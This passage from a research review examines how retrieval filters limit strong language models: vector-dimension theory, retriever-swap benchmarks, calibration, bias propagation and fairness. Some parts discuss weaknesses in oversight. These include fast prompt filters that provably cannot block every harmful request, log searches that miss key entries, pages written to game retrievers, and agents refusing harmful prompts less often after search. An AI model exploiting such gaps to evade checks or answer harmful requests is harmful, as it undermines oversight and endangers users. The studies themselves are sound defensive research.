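| Gemini Embed | Single-vector | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 Embed | Single-vector | 4.8% | 19.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 language model, read all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly. If it had to search the full collection through Promptriever and read only the top 100 results, it could find at most 18.9% of the right profiles. Its perfect score on the 46 profiles therefore doesn't predict how well the two models would perform together.

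General benchmark scores don't reveal the problem either. Among the six single-vector models that Weller and colleagues compared, Qwen3 Embed had the highest average on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests, but the second-lowest recall on LIMIT. LIMIT is unusual, though. The answers to its questions overlap far more than those in the standard datasets that Weller and colleagues examined, and its wording favors BM25 because the question and the profile use the same word. When they replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", Qwen3's score fell by 39% and BM25's fell by 89%, which put BM25 below most of the embedding models.

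Vector length can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the small version fits in 12 numbers per vector and the single-vector models in the table have over 3,000. Unfamiliar material isn't the main reason either. Weller and colleagues trained an embedding model on similar questions about other items, and it still placed at most 2.8% of the right profiles in its top ten. Training it on the test questions themselves raised that to over 98%.

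Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, saw the same pattern with a larger model. After training on some of LIMIT's questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered those perfectly but found only 6.8% of the right profiles for the remaining questions, even though every one of those profiles had been an answer during training. A multi-vector model trained on the same questions found 99.8%. The single-vector model had apparently memorised where to put each training question instead of learning how the words of a question relate to a profile.

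### Ordinary queries

Wikum and colleagues then tested whether vector length limits more realistic searches. They used 20 datasets, including BEIR tasks and BRIGHT, a set of complex questions that often share few words with their relevant documents. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the answer key to look for the best possible vector for each query. The recall of these ideal query vectors shows how high recall could go with those document vectors.

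Recall was over 95% on nearly every dataset, even with DistilBERT, a small model with 768 numbers per vector. The exception was a dataset where a typical query has about 529 relevant documents. This fits the theory, since queries with more relevant documents need longer vectors. The trained query encoders did far worse. When the number of results equalled the number of relevant documents, their recall rarely exceeded 50% and was often below 25%. On BRIGHT, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model reached 98% on its training questions but about 25% on new ones. Returning 100 results raised recall but did not close the gap.

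The ideal vectors are a generous comparison, because no encoder sees the answers. Wikum and colleagues also accept that part of the gap comes from how they trained the models. Still, the results show that the document vectors rarely rule out the right answer. For ordinary queries with a few relevant documents, the evidence favours Bangachev and colleagues' view that short vectors are seldom the obstacle.

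Longer vectors may still help, and *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that vector length and model size together predict retrieval performance well. But a developer whose retriever misses half the relevant documents would probably gain more from a better query encoder than from longer vectors. Developers may also be able to find some of the gaps in advance. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found experimentally that standard retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that small classifiers can predict which entities those are.

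Better query encoders may be hard to train. Wikum and colleagues constructed a search task that a small neural network can perform perfectly, but that is practically impossible to learn from aggregate statistics of the training data, which many standard training methods rely on under certain conditions. The right documents depend on whether a query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing one word can change the whole answer. A method that examines individual examples and solves the resulting equations can learn the task easily. The proof shows that common training methods can fail to find good vectors even when they exist. It doesn't show that current retrievers fall short for this reason, and real queries seldom depend on odd and even counts.

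### Queries that combine conditions

Short vectors have more trouble with queries that combine several conditions, each with alternatives. Suppose a shopper wants a jacket that is black or navy, and is made of cotton or linen. A simple retriever might give a point for each accepted value. A black cotton jacket would get two points, but so would a polyester jacket that comes in both black and navy, although it fails the second condition. A longer vector could reserve a number for "black or navy", but it would need one for every set of colours a shopper might name, which is about a million sets for 20 colours.

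Multi-vector models handle this more naturally. The colour part of the query counts only its best match, so the second colour adds nothing to the score, and the missing material lowers it. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a family of queries of this form, the size of the single vectors needed to rank every relevant document ahead of the others grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of multi-vector representations grows only as the sixth power of that number.

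*Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) notes that Weller and colleagues suggested multi-vector models as a way around the limit but did not prove that they are more expressive than single-vector models. The paper's own proof is about reproducing a multi-vector model's exact scores, but Agarwal and colleagues show that fairly short single vectors can still get the ranking right in that case.

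The new proof is about growth, and its constants are far too large to be practical. With only two conditions, the multi-vector construction uses more than 700 million vectors per document. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also built a test, ANDOR, with 50,000 product descriptions and shopping queries that combine seven to nine conditions. Many of the wrong products fail only one condition.

After fine-tuning, GTE-ModernColBERT's recall at 2 was about twice that of the single-vector models, and its recall at 100 was 58% higher. The fairest comparison used Jina Embeddings v4, which can produce either kind of representation from the same network. Agarwal and colleagues trained both kinds together, and the multi-vector version's recall was 105% higher at 2 and 62% higher at 100. However, storing a 100-token description takes 12,800 numbers in multi-vector form, compared with 2,048 as a single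 vector.

The single vectors may have been long enough despite this gap. Each ANDOR test query has exactly two right products, so five numbers per vector could in principle represent all the test answers. As with LIMIT, the models may have failed to learn such a representation. But a working shop search has to set its product vectors before the queries arrive, and many real queries match hundreds of products, so the theoretical limit is more relevant there.

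For queries that combine conditions, the evidence favours Weller and colleagues' warning about single vectors, although it is better evidence of a practical weakness than of a strict impossibility. That weakness could affect oversight as well as shopping. An investigator makes the same kind of query when searching an agent's logs for any of several accounts, together with any of several file types and any of several actions. An embedding search could leave out the one entry that meets every condition and return a page of entries that meet only some of them.

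*NeoMME* (2026) points out that these proofs and artificial tests don't show that multi-vector search is better on every task, and that its storage grows with the length of the text. Its scoring also takes more computation, which reduces the savings that justified using a filter.

### Filters that run faster than the model

Prompt filters block harmful requests before a model receives them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. They acknowledge that the models they constructed for the proof may be contrived.

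The theorem rules out a guarantee that a fast filter will work for every model. Only testing can show how many attacks a filter misses on the models that companies deploy. The theorem applies to filters that work from outside the model, whereas an activation probe works from the inside and uses the model's own processing of the prompt. The theorem neither rules out such a probe nor shows that one would succeed.

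## Experiments that change the retriever and keep the model

The most direct way to measure how much a retriever's limits hurt a strong model is to change only the retriever, keep the documents, questions and model the same, and compare the answers. Researchers can't run this test on live web search, because its index and ranking keep changing and outsiders can't inspect them.

Chen and colleagues built BrowseComp-Plus, the collection of about 100,000 documents from the first section, for tests of this kind. They started with an existing set of 1,266 questions about facts that are hard to find on the web. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer, and it searched for web pages that supported the answer. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, and 830 questions remained. Each question has an average of about six evidence documents, about three of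 which contain the answer. Most of the other documents in the collection are pages that Google returned for parts of the questions, so many look relevant.

Every search returned the opening text of five documents. The table compares 2025 results for BM25, a word-matching formula, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the best embedding model tested.

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 | Correct answers lost by using BM25 | Searches per question, BM25 / Qwen3 |
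|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 20% | 23.2 / 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 22% | 25.9 / 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% | 33% | 19.5 / 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 34% | 7.4 / 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 57% | 11.2 / 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 59% | 10.4 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 66% | 0.9 / 0.9 |

Every model did better with the embedding retriever. The weaker models could have answered most of the questions with the right documents. Qwen3-32B scored 83.3% when it was given all the evidence and 10.4% when it had to search.

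Later experiments that swapped retrievers on the same questions found gaps at least as large. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight agents with eight retrievers. Accuracy was 33–36% with BM25, about 50% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 65–67% with their own AgentIR-4B, which is half the size of the Qwen model. AgentIR-4B reads both the query and the reasoning that the agent writes before each search. For example, the query "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric" looks like a search for a recording or games studio, but the reasoning before it explains that the agent wants a musician who made a track in a studio's back room. Another retriever rewrote each query without access to that reasoning, and two of the three agents did worse with it than with BM25.

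*CORE* (2026) reports that one of those agents answered only 4.6% of the questions from memory, but 62.6% when it searched with AgentIR-4B's ranking. Reranking the results and improving the agent's context management added another 17.5 points. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) extended the benchmark to other languages and also found large gaps between retrievers. The gaps were consistent across agents, although each combination was run only once.

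### Searching again

A search agent can give a document many chances to pass the filter by rewording its query, whereas the two-stage calculation assumed only one chance. When the query was the full question, BM25's top five results included 1.2% of the evidence documents and Qwen3-Embedding-8B's included 14.5%. When GPT-5 wrote its own queries and ran more than 20 searches per question, it retrieved 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with Qwen3. Qwen3's recall fell from 12 times BM25's to 1.3 times, though the gap between them grew from 13.3 to 17.3 percentage points.

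Stronger models also tend to search more, which makes it hard to separate the effect of searching from that of ability. The gpt-oss models give a cleaner comparison because the same model can run at low, medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B made about two searches per question and scored 9.5% with BM25 and 24.9% with Qwen3. At high effort, it made about 19 searches per question and scored 28.7% with BM25 and 42.9% with Qwen3. High effort with the worse retriever, BM25, beat low effort with Qwen3, but switching to Qwen3 still added about 15 points at low effort and 14 at high effort.

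The models in the table seem to search thoroughly by default more than in response to poor results. GPT-5 made only 7% more searches with BM25 than with Qwen3, although BM25 retrieved much less of the evidence. The worst cases show some sign of a response. In one variant of the *AgentIR* experiments, the 11% of runs that never retrieved an evidence document averaged 37 searches, compared with 27 across all runs.

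A model that keeps searching can also run out of time or budget before it answers. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and a limit of 100 rounds per question. The model averaged 74 searches and retrieved 75% of the evidence, but it hit the limit on 354 of the 830 questions, and those were counted as wrong. Its accuracy was 45% overall and about 79% on the questions it finished.

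How a model searches matters, as well as how often it searches. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same BM25 search tool. Opus scored 69.8% with about 9 tool calls per question, and GPT-5.5 scored 83.1% with about 19. When a guess proved wrong, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, while Opus often kept searching for more about the same candidate.

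On some tasks, the retriever limits even very capable models. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests how well systems find the earlier papers that inspired a piece of research. Agents built on more capable models found more of them, but even the best agent's recall stayed close to that of a single embedding search. An agent can reach the collection only through its queries, and it may not know which words would lead to a paper whose relevance nobody has pointed out. When the researchers added the missing papers to the candidates, stronger rerankers improved more than weaker ones. Dropping a relevant document therefore hurts a strong model's results more, because the strong model would have made better use of it.

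### Whether the model notices what is missing

A model that can't find the evidence could at least report less confidence in its answer. Chen and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage and calculated a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from accuracy. If a model detected that BM25 was leaving out evidence, its confidence would fall along with its accuracy, and the calibration error would stay about the same.

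Calibration error rose for most models when BM25 replaced Qwen3. It went from 9 to 14 points for GPT-5, from 13 to 22 for Claude Opus 4, and from 55 to 69 for GPT-4.1. If these errors are mostly overconfidence, GPT-4.1's confidence fell by roughly 7 points while its accuracy fell by 21, and its confidence was still about 80% on answers that were right 15% of the time. On the same assumption, GPT-5's confidence fell by about 10 points while its accuracy fell by 14. GPT-5's confidence seems to have followed its accuracy down much more closely than GPT-4.1's did, though not all the way.

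Qwen3-32B and o3 were exceptions in the original results because their calibration error was lower with the worse retriever, BM25. Qwen3-32B was badly calibrated with both retrievers, with an error of 60 points with the Qwen3 embedding retriever and 57 with BM25. For o3, the error was 17 points with the embedding retriever and 13 with BM25. Hsu and colleagues scored o3's answers again with a newer model as judge and got 33 points with the embedding retriever and 39 with BM25, which is the usual pattern. The new judge changed o3's accuracy by less than 3 points, so the two analyses presumably also treated its confidence statements differently. The original result depends too much on the scoring to show that o3 noticed missing evidence especially well.

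Newer models aren't reliably better calibrated. In Hsu and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5 but had more than twice the calibration error (15.7 points against 7.2).

Readers don't get much warning from the citations either. With BM25, only 37% of the documents that GPT-4.1 cited were among those the students had marked as evidence, compared with 58.5% with Qwen3. For GPT-5, the figures were 72% and 83%. If a developer had tested these models with the better retriever and claimed that they signal honestly when they are unsure, that claim would have been too generous for most of them with a worse retriever.

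### Why the studies disagree about which retriever is better

BM25's poor results in 2025 were partly due to its settings. One setting controls how much repeated words count, and another controls how much long documents are penalised. The default values suit short passages, but the documents in BrowseComp-Plus average nearly 8,000 tokens. Meng and colleagues kept gpt-oss-20b as the agent and changed these settings. They also tried splitting the documents into passages of up to 250 words.

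| Search tool for gpt-oss-20b | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BM25 on documents, default settings | 25.9% |
| BM25 on documents, settings chosen for long documents | 50.6% |
| BM25 on passages, default settings | 57.2% |
| BM25 on passages, top 50 reranked by a 3-billion-parameter model | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B on documents | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B on passages | 41.7% |

With whole documents and default settings, Qwen3 is 16 points ahead, but with passages, BM25 is 15 points ahead. Meng and colleagues warn that they chose the long-document settings using the test questions, which inflates the result for those settings but doesn't affect the result for passages. With reranking, a 20-billion-parameter agent came within about a point of GPT-5's best result from 2025.

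Hsu and colleagues got a similar result with stronger models. On a sample of 100 questions, changing only BM25's two settings raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 64% to 82%. On the full set, GPT-5 with their BM25 tool scored 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% that the 2025 run with Qwen3 gets under their judge. Their tool also changed how the agent reads results, so the second comparison isn't a pure swap. (Scores for the same run vary by a few points between papers because the judges differ. Tevatron's *BrowseComp-Plus Leaderboard* has itself moved from GPT-4.1 to an open-weight judge.)

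In that tool, each search saves up to 1,000 results but shows the agent only five excerpts, and the agent can ask for more. Raising the number of saved results from 5 to 1,000 increased the share of evidence in GPT-5.4's lists from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the model never looked at excerpts from more than 74.7% of the evidence. The filter's recall is therefore nearly perfect when measured on the saved lists, but the model still misses a quarter of the evidence, now mostly because of its own choices about what to read.

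The way an agent writes its queries also affects which retriever does better. In *SAGE*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had one agent, DR Tulu, search 200,000 scientific papers with different retrievers. On questions with a single right paper, the agent found it 81.2% of the time with BM25, but only 63.0% and 49.3% with two embedding models. DR Tulu writes its searches as strings of keywords, which suit BM25 because it matches words. Meng and colleagues' agents did the same, and one that was looking for a football match searched for "'90+7' attendance 61700". Turning such searches into ordinary questions significantly improved the embedding retrievers' results.

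BM25 did worse than the better embedding model on SAGE's open-ended questions, which have about 10 to 18 relevant papers each. It found 30.7% of the relevant material, weighted by importance, compared with 33.0% for the embedding model. On the single-answer questions, returning ten papers instead of five raised the embedding model's score from 46.9% to 63.0%, but BM25 scored 75.8% with only five.

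A larger collection can also narrow the gap. When Chen and colleagues added 9.7 million general web pages to BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with BM25 and fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with the embedding model. BM25 probably gained because a larger collection gives a better estimate of which words are rare. The researchers ran this test only with weak models that search once or twice per question, so the result may not hold for models that search twenty times.

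These studies all found that the first stage can change the answers a great deal. Their results differ on which product is better because a retriever's recall depends on its settings, how the documents are divided and how the agent phrases its searches. A developer who replaces the strong model may therefore change the filter's recall even if the filter itself stays the same.

### When the search tool matters less

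In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), changing the search tool made little difference to coding agents that had to find and edit the right files in a software project. With the same language model, the share of tasks where the agents edited exactly the right files varied by only about 0.04 across an ordinary command line, a word index, an embedding index and a router between them. Across four setups with three language models, the share ranged from 0.03 to 0.30.

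The test was small. The tools differed by about four of 96 tasks, and the models' scores correspond to one and nine of 30. Scores this low also leave little room for a better tool to show an advantage. Still, there are good reasons to expect retrieval to matter less here. The largest project in the main dataset had 2,752 files, and code contains distinctive names that a model can often guess. In a separate search test, Xue and colleagues had a language model add likely names to each query, and BM25 then matched or beat the embedding model on all four sets of Python queries.

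Better recall can also fail to improve the result because the next stage can't use what the filter now lets through. *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank* (2026) describes a system that picks the right software tool from a large registry. In about 70% of its misses, the right tool wasn't among the first 15 candidates. Replacing BM25 with an embedding model raised recall at 15 from 54.9% to 62.5%, but final accuracy rose by less than one point, to 39.7%. When the right tool was among the candidates, the reranker picked it about 71% of the time with BM25 but only 64% of the time with the embedding model. The reranker apparently had trouble recognising the additional correct tools.

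Some agents search without a retriever. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents search the raw files of BrowseComp-Plus with command-line tools such as grep, which finds exact strings of text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% with the retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% with direct search, and the total cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The direct-search agent also ran in different software, Claude Code, which may account for some of the gain. But GPT-5.4 nano, a smaller model in a minimal setup, also improved on a sample of 100 questions, from 45% with Qwen3 to 61% when it could only read files and use grep.

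Sonnet answered 176 questions correctly by direct search that it got wrong with the retriever. The retriever had returned all the documents containing the answer for 59 of these questions, some of them for 83, and none for only 34. Li and colleagues attribute most of direct search's advantage to what the agent can do inside a document, such as checking an exact phrase and reading the lines around it. Researchers miss such losses when they count only whole documents. GPT-5.4 nano scored 73% with a full command line and 45% with the retriever, although it reached only half as many of the documents containing the answer with the command line.

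Direct search works much worse in larger collections. With 200,000 documents instead of 100,000, the Sonnet agent's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and its costs more than doubled. With 400,000, accuracy was 37.5%. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) found the same limit by giving one agent different tools. On the full collection, the agent scored 69.4 with BM25, 32.5 points higher than with direct file search. On the smallest collection, direct file search had done about as well as a plain BM25 search without an agent. A strong model may therefore do better without a retriever in a small archive, but in a large one it needs some ranking of the whole collection to find a place to start.

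### Retrieval compared with reading more

A filter can also help by removing material that would confuse the model. Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, tested nine models on 508 questions about the medical records of 68 hospital patients. The patients had a median of 400 notes each, many with text copied from earlier notes. In one condition, the model read as many of the newest notes as fit in its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). In another, an embedding retriever picked the 50 most relevant documents.

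With retrieval, the models' answers included at least as large a share of the required facts as when the models read the newest notes. Retrieval also reduced the text they read by 69% on average and, at Claude Opus 4.7's prices, would have cut the cost of running the benchmark by 86%. The share of facts rose most for the weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which gained 18 percentage points, compared with 3 for GPT-5.4 Nano. BM25 was less dependable, helping some models and hurting others.

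Some of retrieval's advantage comes from reaching old notes. For 63 questions, the earliest evidence lay more than 180,000 tokens back, and models reading the newest notes did much worse on those. Many records were too long for the models to read whole, so the study didn't always compare retrieval with reading the full record. But retrieval also helped when the evidence was already in the model's context. When Claude Opus 4.7 read the newest notes and was asked about a patient's latest bone marrow biopsy, it contradicted itself about whether there had been one. With retrieval, it found the report and correctly described the result as normal.

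Answers were less complete when questions combined facts from several hospital visits. The share of required facts included fell by 13 points with the embedding retriever, 12 points with the newest notes, and 20 points with a more elaborate agent that searched by keyword. Even the best combination of model and method left out about a quarter of the required facts, whereas 99% of the facts in a sample of answers were faithful to the record. Cahoon and colleagues consider omissions potentially more dangerous than invented facts, because a doctor would have to go through the record to discover them. In this setting a good retriever did no worse than the realistic alternative, but both omitted required facts.

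### What fixed questions and documents leave out

In these experiments, researchers can measure what a retriever missed because they already know the answers. Every question in BrowseComp-Plus has an answer somewhere in the collection, so an agent that keeps searching will sometimes be rewarded, and researchers can't observe whether it would recognise that a collection holds no answer. Someone investigating an incident doesn't know how many relevant documents exist, so they can't tell whether an agent that found three has found them all.

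The way the questions were chosen probably makes retrieval look easier than it is. Chen and colleagues dropped questions if o3 failed to provide supporting pages despite being given the answer, or if the students couldn't complete the evidence. The remaining questions rely on evidence that a model-led search or a patient student could find, so the test may leave out the kind of evidence that a filter is most likely to miss in practice.

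The documents also stay fixed during the experiment, and nobody writes them to influence the ranking. A company that wants its product recommended, or an attacker who wants a message to look harmless, can study the filter and adapt to it, so 79% recall on a fixed collection doesn't predict recall against them. The experiments also score whether answers are correct, and a retriever could change how biased a model's answers are, or which requests it refuses, without changing that score.

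## Experiments on bias and safety behaviour passed on by the first stage

Two retrievers can have the same recall and still favour different documents. If one returns mostly biographies of men, each answer may be correct and well sourced while the answers as a whole over-represent men. Retrieved text may also change how a model handles requests it would otherwise refuse.

### What embedding retrievers prefer

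To isolate individual preferences, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that differed in one respect. They started from Wikipedia articles with annotated facts, such as where a person studied, and turned 250 facts into questions for each test. Exactly one sentence in each article answered the question, so the researchers could move it or change the text around it. They compared:

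- the answering sentence alone with the same sentence followed by the rest of the article
- the answering sentence at the start of the document with the same sentence at the end
- a document that used the question's own name for something ("US") with one that used another name ("United States")
- a document that repeated the subject's name in later sentences with one that didn't

Both documents in each pair contained the answer, but the retrievers consistently gave a higher score to the one that was shorter, put the answer first, matched the question's wording or repeated the name. Fayyaz and colleagues measured each preference with a paired t-statistic, which is the average difference in score divided by its standard error. With 250 pairs, a value above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For Dragon+, one of the better retrievers, the t-statistic for matching short names reached 16.6.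 The retrievers often preferred brevity, early answers and literal wording more strongly than they preferred a document with the answer to one without it. A likely reason is that one embedding has to represent the whole text, so every unrelated sentence dilutes the relevant one.

The researchers then combined several preferences in one test. In one example, the question was who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. The decoy document contained the game's title twice, followed by a sentence about its mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, Ubisoft, but in a sentence between two copies of a passage about a town in Nigeria. Each of the eight retrievers ranked the document with the evidence higher in only 1 to 20 of the 250 pairs (0.4% to 8.0%). The two best results came from ColBERT v2, a multi-vector model, and ReasonIR-8B, so neither multiple vectors nor a larger model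 solved the problem.

The retrievers' preferences also affected the answers. GPT-4o was right on 93.6% of questions when it read the evidence documents. With the decoys, it did slightly worse than with no document, partly because it sometimes replied that the document didn't contain the information. When the decoys also contained a false answer, the retrievers preferred the decoy in every pair, and accuracy fell 34% below the level with no document.

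Ordinary collections contain few documents like these. Five of the same retrievers ranked 68–75% of the right passages in their top ten on a standard set of search questions, so the 8% figure is a poor guide to everyday recall. It is more relevant to collections where someone benefits from having their page retrieved, since anyone can write a short page that repeats a name and puts a false claim near the beginning. An agent's log could produce the same pattern without an attacker if the one entry that matters is a line in the middle of a long routine record.

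### How a retriever's bias reaches the answer

The strong model has leanings of its own, so a skewed retriever doesn't necessarily make its answers equally skewed. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, measured how the two biases combine. They wrote questions with many correct answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?", and scored each answer +1 if it named a woman and −1 if it named a man. They also asked models political questions with a choice between a conservative answer (+1) and a liberal one (−1). The bias is the average score over all questions, from −1 to 1.

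They fine-tuned a small embedding model, GTE-base, into 120 versions with different biases, half for each set of questions. They then connected 20 versions from each half to six language models, which made 240 systems. Each system retrieved one document per question. In every case, the system's bias rose roughly in a straight line with the embedder's:

system bias = s × embedder bias + model bias + ε

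The embedder's bias is the average score of the documents it ranks first, and the model's bias is the average score of its answers when it is given no documents. The sensitivity, s, is how much the answers' scores change with the documents' scores. The last term, ε, covers everything else, including how relevant the documents are.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the study, scored −0.57 on the gender questions without documents. The original embedder scored −0.25, and the system combining them scored −0.64. The system's bias reached zero when the embedder's bias was +0.32. A straight line through these two system results has a slope of about 1.12 and gives an estimated system bias of about −0.36 with a neutral embedder.

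| Embedder bias | System bias | Men among the answers |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 (original) | −0.64 | 82% |
| 0 (neutral) | about −0.36 | 68% |
| +0.32 (biased towards women) | 0 | 50% |

With a neutral embedder, the first term of the equation is zero, but the model's own bias towards men remains. To cancel it, the embedder has to favour women, returning documents about them for roughly two-thirds of the questions. An audit of the retriever alone would approve the neutral version and flag the one that produces balanced answers.

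A neutral embedder sometimes works nearly as well. On the political questions, Llama 405B scored −0.81 alone and −0.47 with the original embedder, and the system reached zero when the embedder's bias was only +0.04. The same calculation puts the system's bias with a neutral embedder at about −0.04, so the model's strong leaning almost disappeared once it had a document to read. The prompt may explain this, because it included an instruction to answer the political questions "based on the CONTEXT", which the gender prompt lacked. The result also means that ε can be large (about 0.77 here), so a developer can't predict the system's bias by measuring the embedder's and the model's biases separately and adding them.

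The embedder's bias has to be chosen to suit the strong model. For Mistral 7B, the embedder that balanced the political answers had a bias of +0.53. With Llama 405B, the same embedder would give the system a bias of about +0.49 by the estimated line, as far to the conservative side as the original system was to the liberal side. Some models hardly respond to the embedder. Kim and colleagues could not balance Qwen 2 7B's political answers with any of their embedders, because the model leaned strongly and had low sensitivity to the embedder's bias.

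Where the correction works, it takes little computing, with each embedder trained in less than two hours on one graphics processor. The versions that balanced the gender answers did about as well as the original on general search tests, and the political versions did slightly worse. But the method balances only the total over a set of questions, so the measured bias could be zero even if the answer to every question about science were a man and the answer to every question about dance were a woman.

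### Several documents at once

Most systems give the model more than one document. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the equation by giving each position in the list its own weight:

system bias = w₁ × bias at position 1 + w₂ × bias at position 2 + … + model bias + ε

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, and the last two terms add up to −0.1. If the first document always favours men and the second always favours women, the system's bias is −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.4. Swapping the documents gives 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = +0.2, so changing the order alone reverses the direction of the bias.

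Zhao and colleagues estimated the weights for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They split the documents into two groups, set the probability of drawing from each group at each position, and measured the answers for every combination on a grid. They then tested the equation on combinations they had left out of the fit. For political bias, the equation explained 90–99% of the variation with two, three or five documents. For gender bias with two documents, it explained about 99% for all four models.

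The equation fit some models less well when they read more documents about men and women. With five documents, it explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma declined to answer more than half of these questions when given its ordinary retrieved documents, and refusals count as zero, which may partly explain the poor fit. Some positions also had negative weights, so a document about a woman in one of those positions went with more answers naming men. The equation assumes that documents have separate effects that add up. Negative weights suggest that the documents interact, and a developer trying to correct the bias of a long list would have to test the whole list.

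In the same study, retrieval made a balanced model biased. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.07 on the gender questions without documents, which is close to even. The document collection scored −0.49 because it contained more men, and the retriever's first choices scored −0.80. With one retrieved document, Llama also scored −0.80. The retriever amplified the collection's imbalance, and the model passed it on in full. The prompt asked for an answer based on the context, so Llama was following its instructions. A developer who tested only the model would find it balanced, but users would get answers that named men nine times out of ten.

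### When a random second stage makes exposure less equal

When Kim and colleagues chose at random from the top three or the top eight retrieved documents, the bias hardly changed, because most of those documents leaned the same way.

In a two-stage recommender system, a random order at the second stage can make attention less equally shared among the people whose posts compete for it, although researchers often treat random order as the most equal option. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022) studied this at Twitter in *Random Isn't Always Fair*. A random order gives every candidate the same chance with a particular user, but some people may appear in many more candidate sets than others.

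Suppose four users each see one post, chosen from two candidates. With the more relevant post first, the users' candidates are A and D, B and D, C and D, and D and A.

| Creator | Candidate sets | Views if the most relevant post wins | Expected views if the order is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ranking by relevance gives everyone one view. A random order gives D half of all views, because D is a candidate for every user. In Bower and colleagues' own example, with ten users and ten creators, the creator who appears in every candidate set gets 2.5 expected views instead of 1. This can happen when a platform fills short candidate sets with popular accounts that aren't especially relevant to the user.

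Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 1,000 items, ten of which were much likelier than the rest to become candidates. Each user had 40 candidates and saw ten. With a random order, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of all views, close to the 25% that ten items would receive if they appeared in every set of 40. Giving items a lower chance of a high rank the more candidate sets they appeared in cut this share to 2%. A standard method that ignores those counts cut it to 6% at its best setting.

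The simulation exaggerates the problem by design. The researchers gave the overrepresented items low relevance, so relevance ranking pushed them down while random order lifted them. If the overrepresented items were also the most relevant, random order would probably be more equal than relevance ranking. Any second stage is also limited by the candidate sets it receives, because an item that appears in only one set can get at most one view, and an item that appears in none gets no views.

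### Refusals after retrieval

Zhao and colleagues also found that models refused less often when given documents. Without documents, Mistral 7B declined to choose on every gender question, so its measured bias was zero. With one retrieved document, it declined on fewer than 1% of them, and its bias score was −0.78. Gemma's refusals on the political questions fell from 89% to 15.5%. These questions were harmless, but other experiments found a similar change with harmful ones.

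Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, compared five small models with agents built on them that could search Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful prompts, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% of the time without search, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini, the only commercial model in the study, went from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia. On prompts that invite stereotypes, Llama 3.2 3B's refusals fell from 80% to 50%. Without search, a version of that model with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed still refused 74%.

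The researchers also measured bias by having another language model grade answers from 1 to 5, with lower scores for more stereotyped answers. Gemma 3 4B's average on one test fell from 4.83 to 2.22 when it could search Wikipedia. Instructions to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering usually helped, but they rarely restored the original refusal rates. Search did not significantly change Llama's safety score on 250 harmless prompts.

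Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval for Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the change came with the first retrieved document, and repeated searches returning ten documents at a time added little. On a separate fact-checking dataset, better search queries raised top-five recall from 16.8% to 49.7%. The improved queries often raised safety scores slightly, but the scores stayed below those of the model without search. The researchers concluded that the mere presence of retrieved content changes how models behave.

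Their experiment can't quite support that conclusion, because turning a model into an agent gives it a tool and instructions to look things up and answer, as well as different text to read. Those instructions alone could reduce refusals. The researchers mention this possibility but did not test an agent whose searches returned irrelevant pages, which would have helped to separate the effect of the text from that of the tool and instructions.

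### Safe models with safe documents

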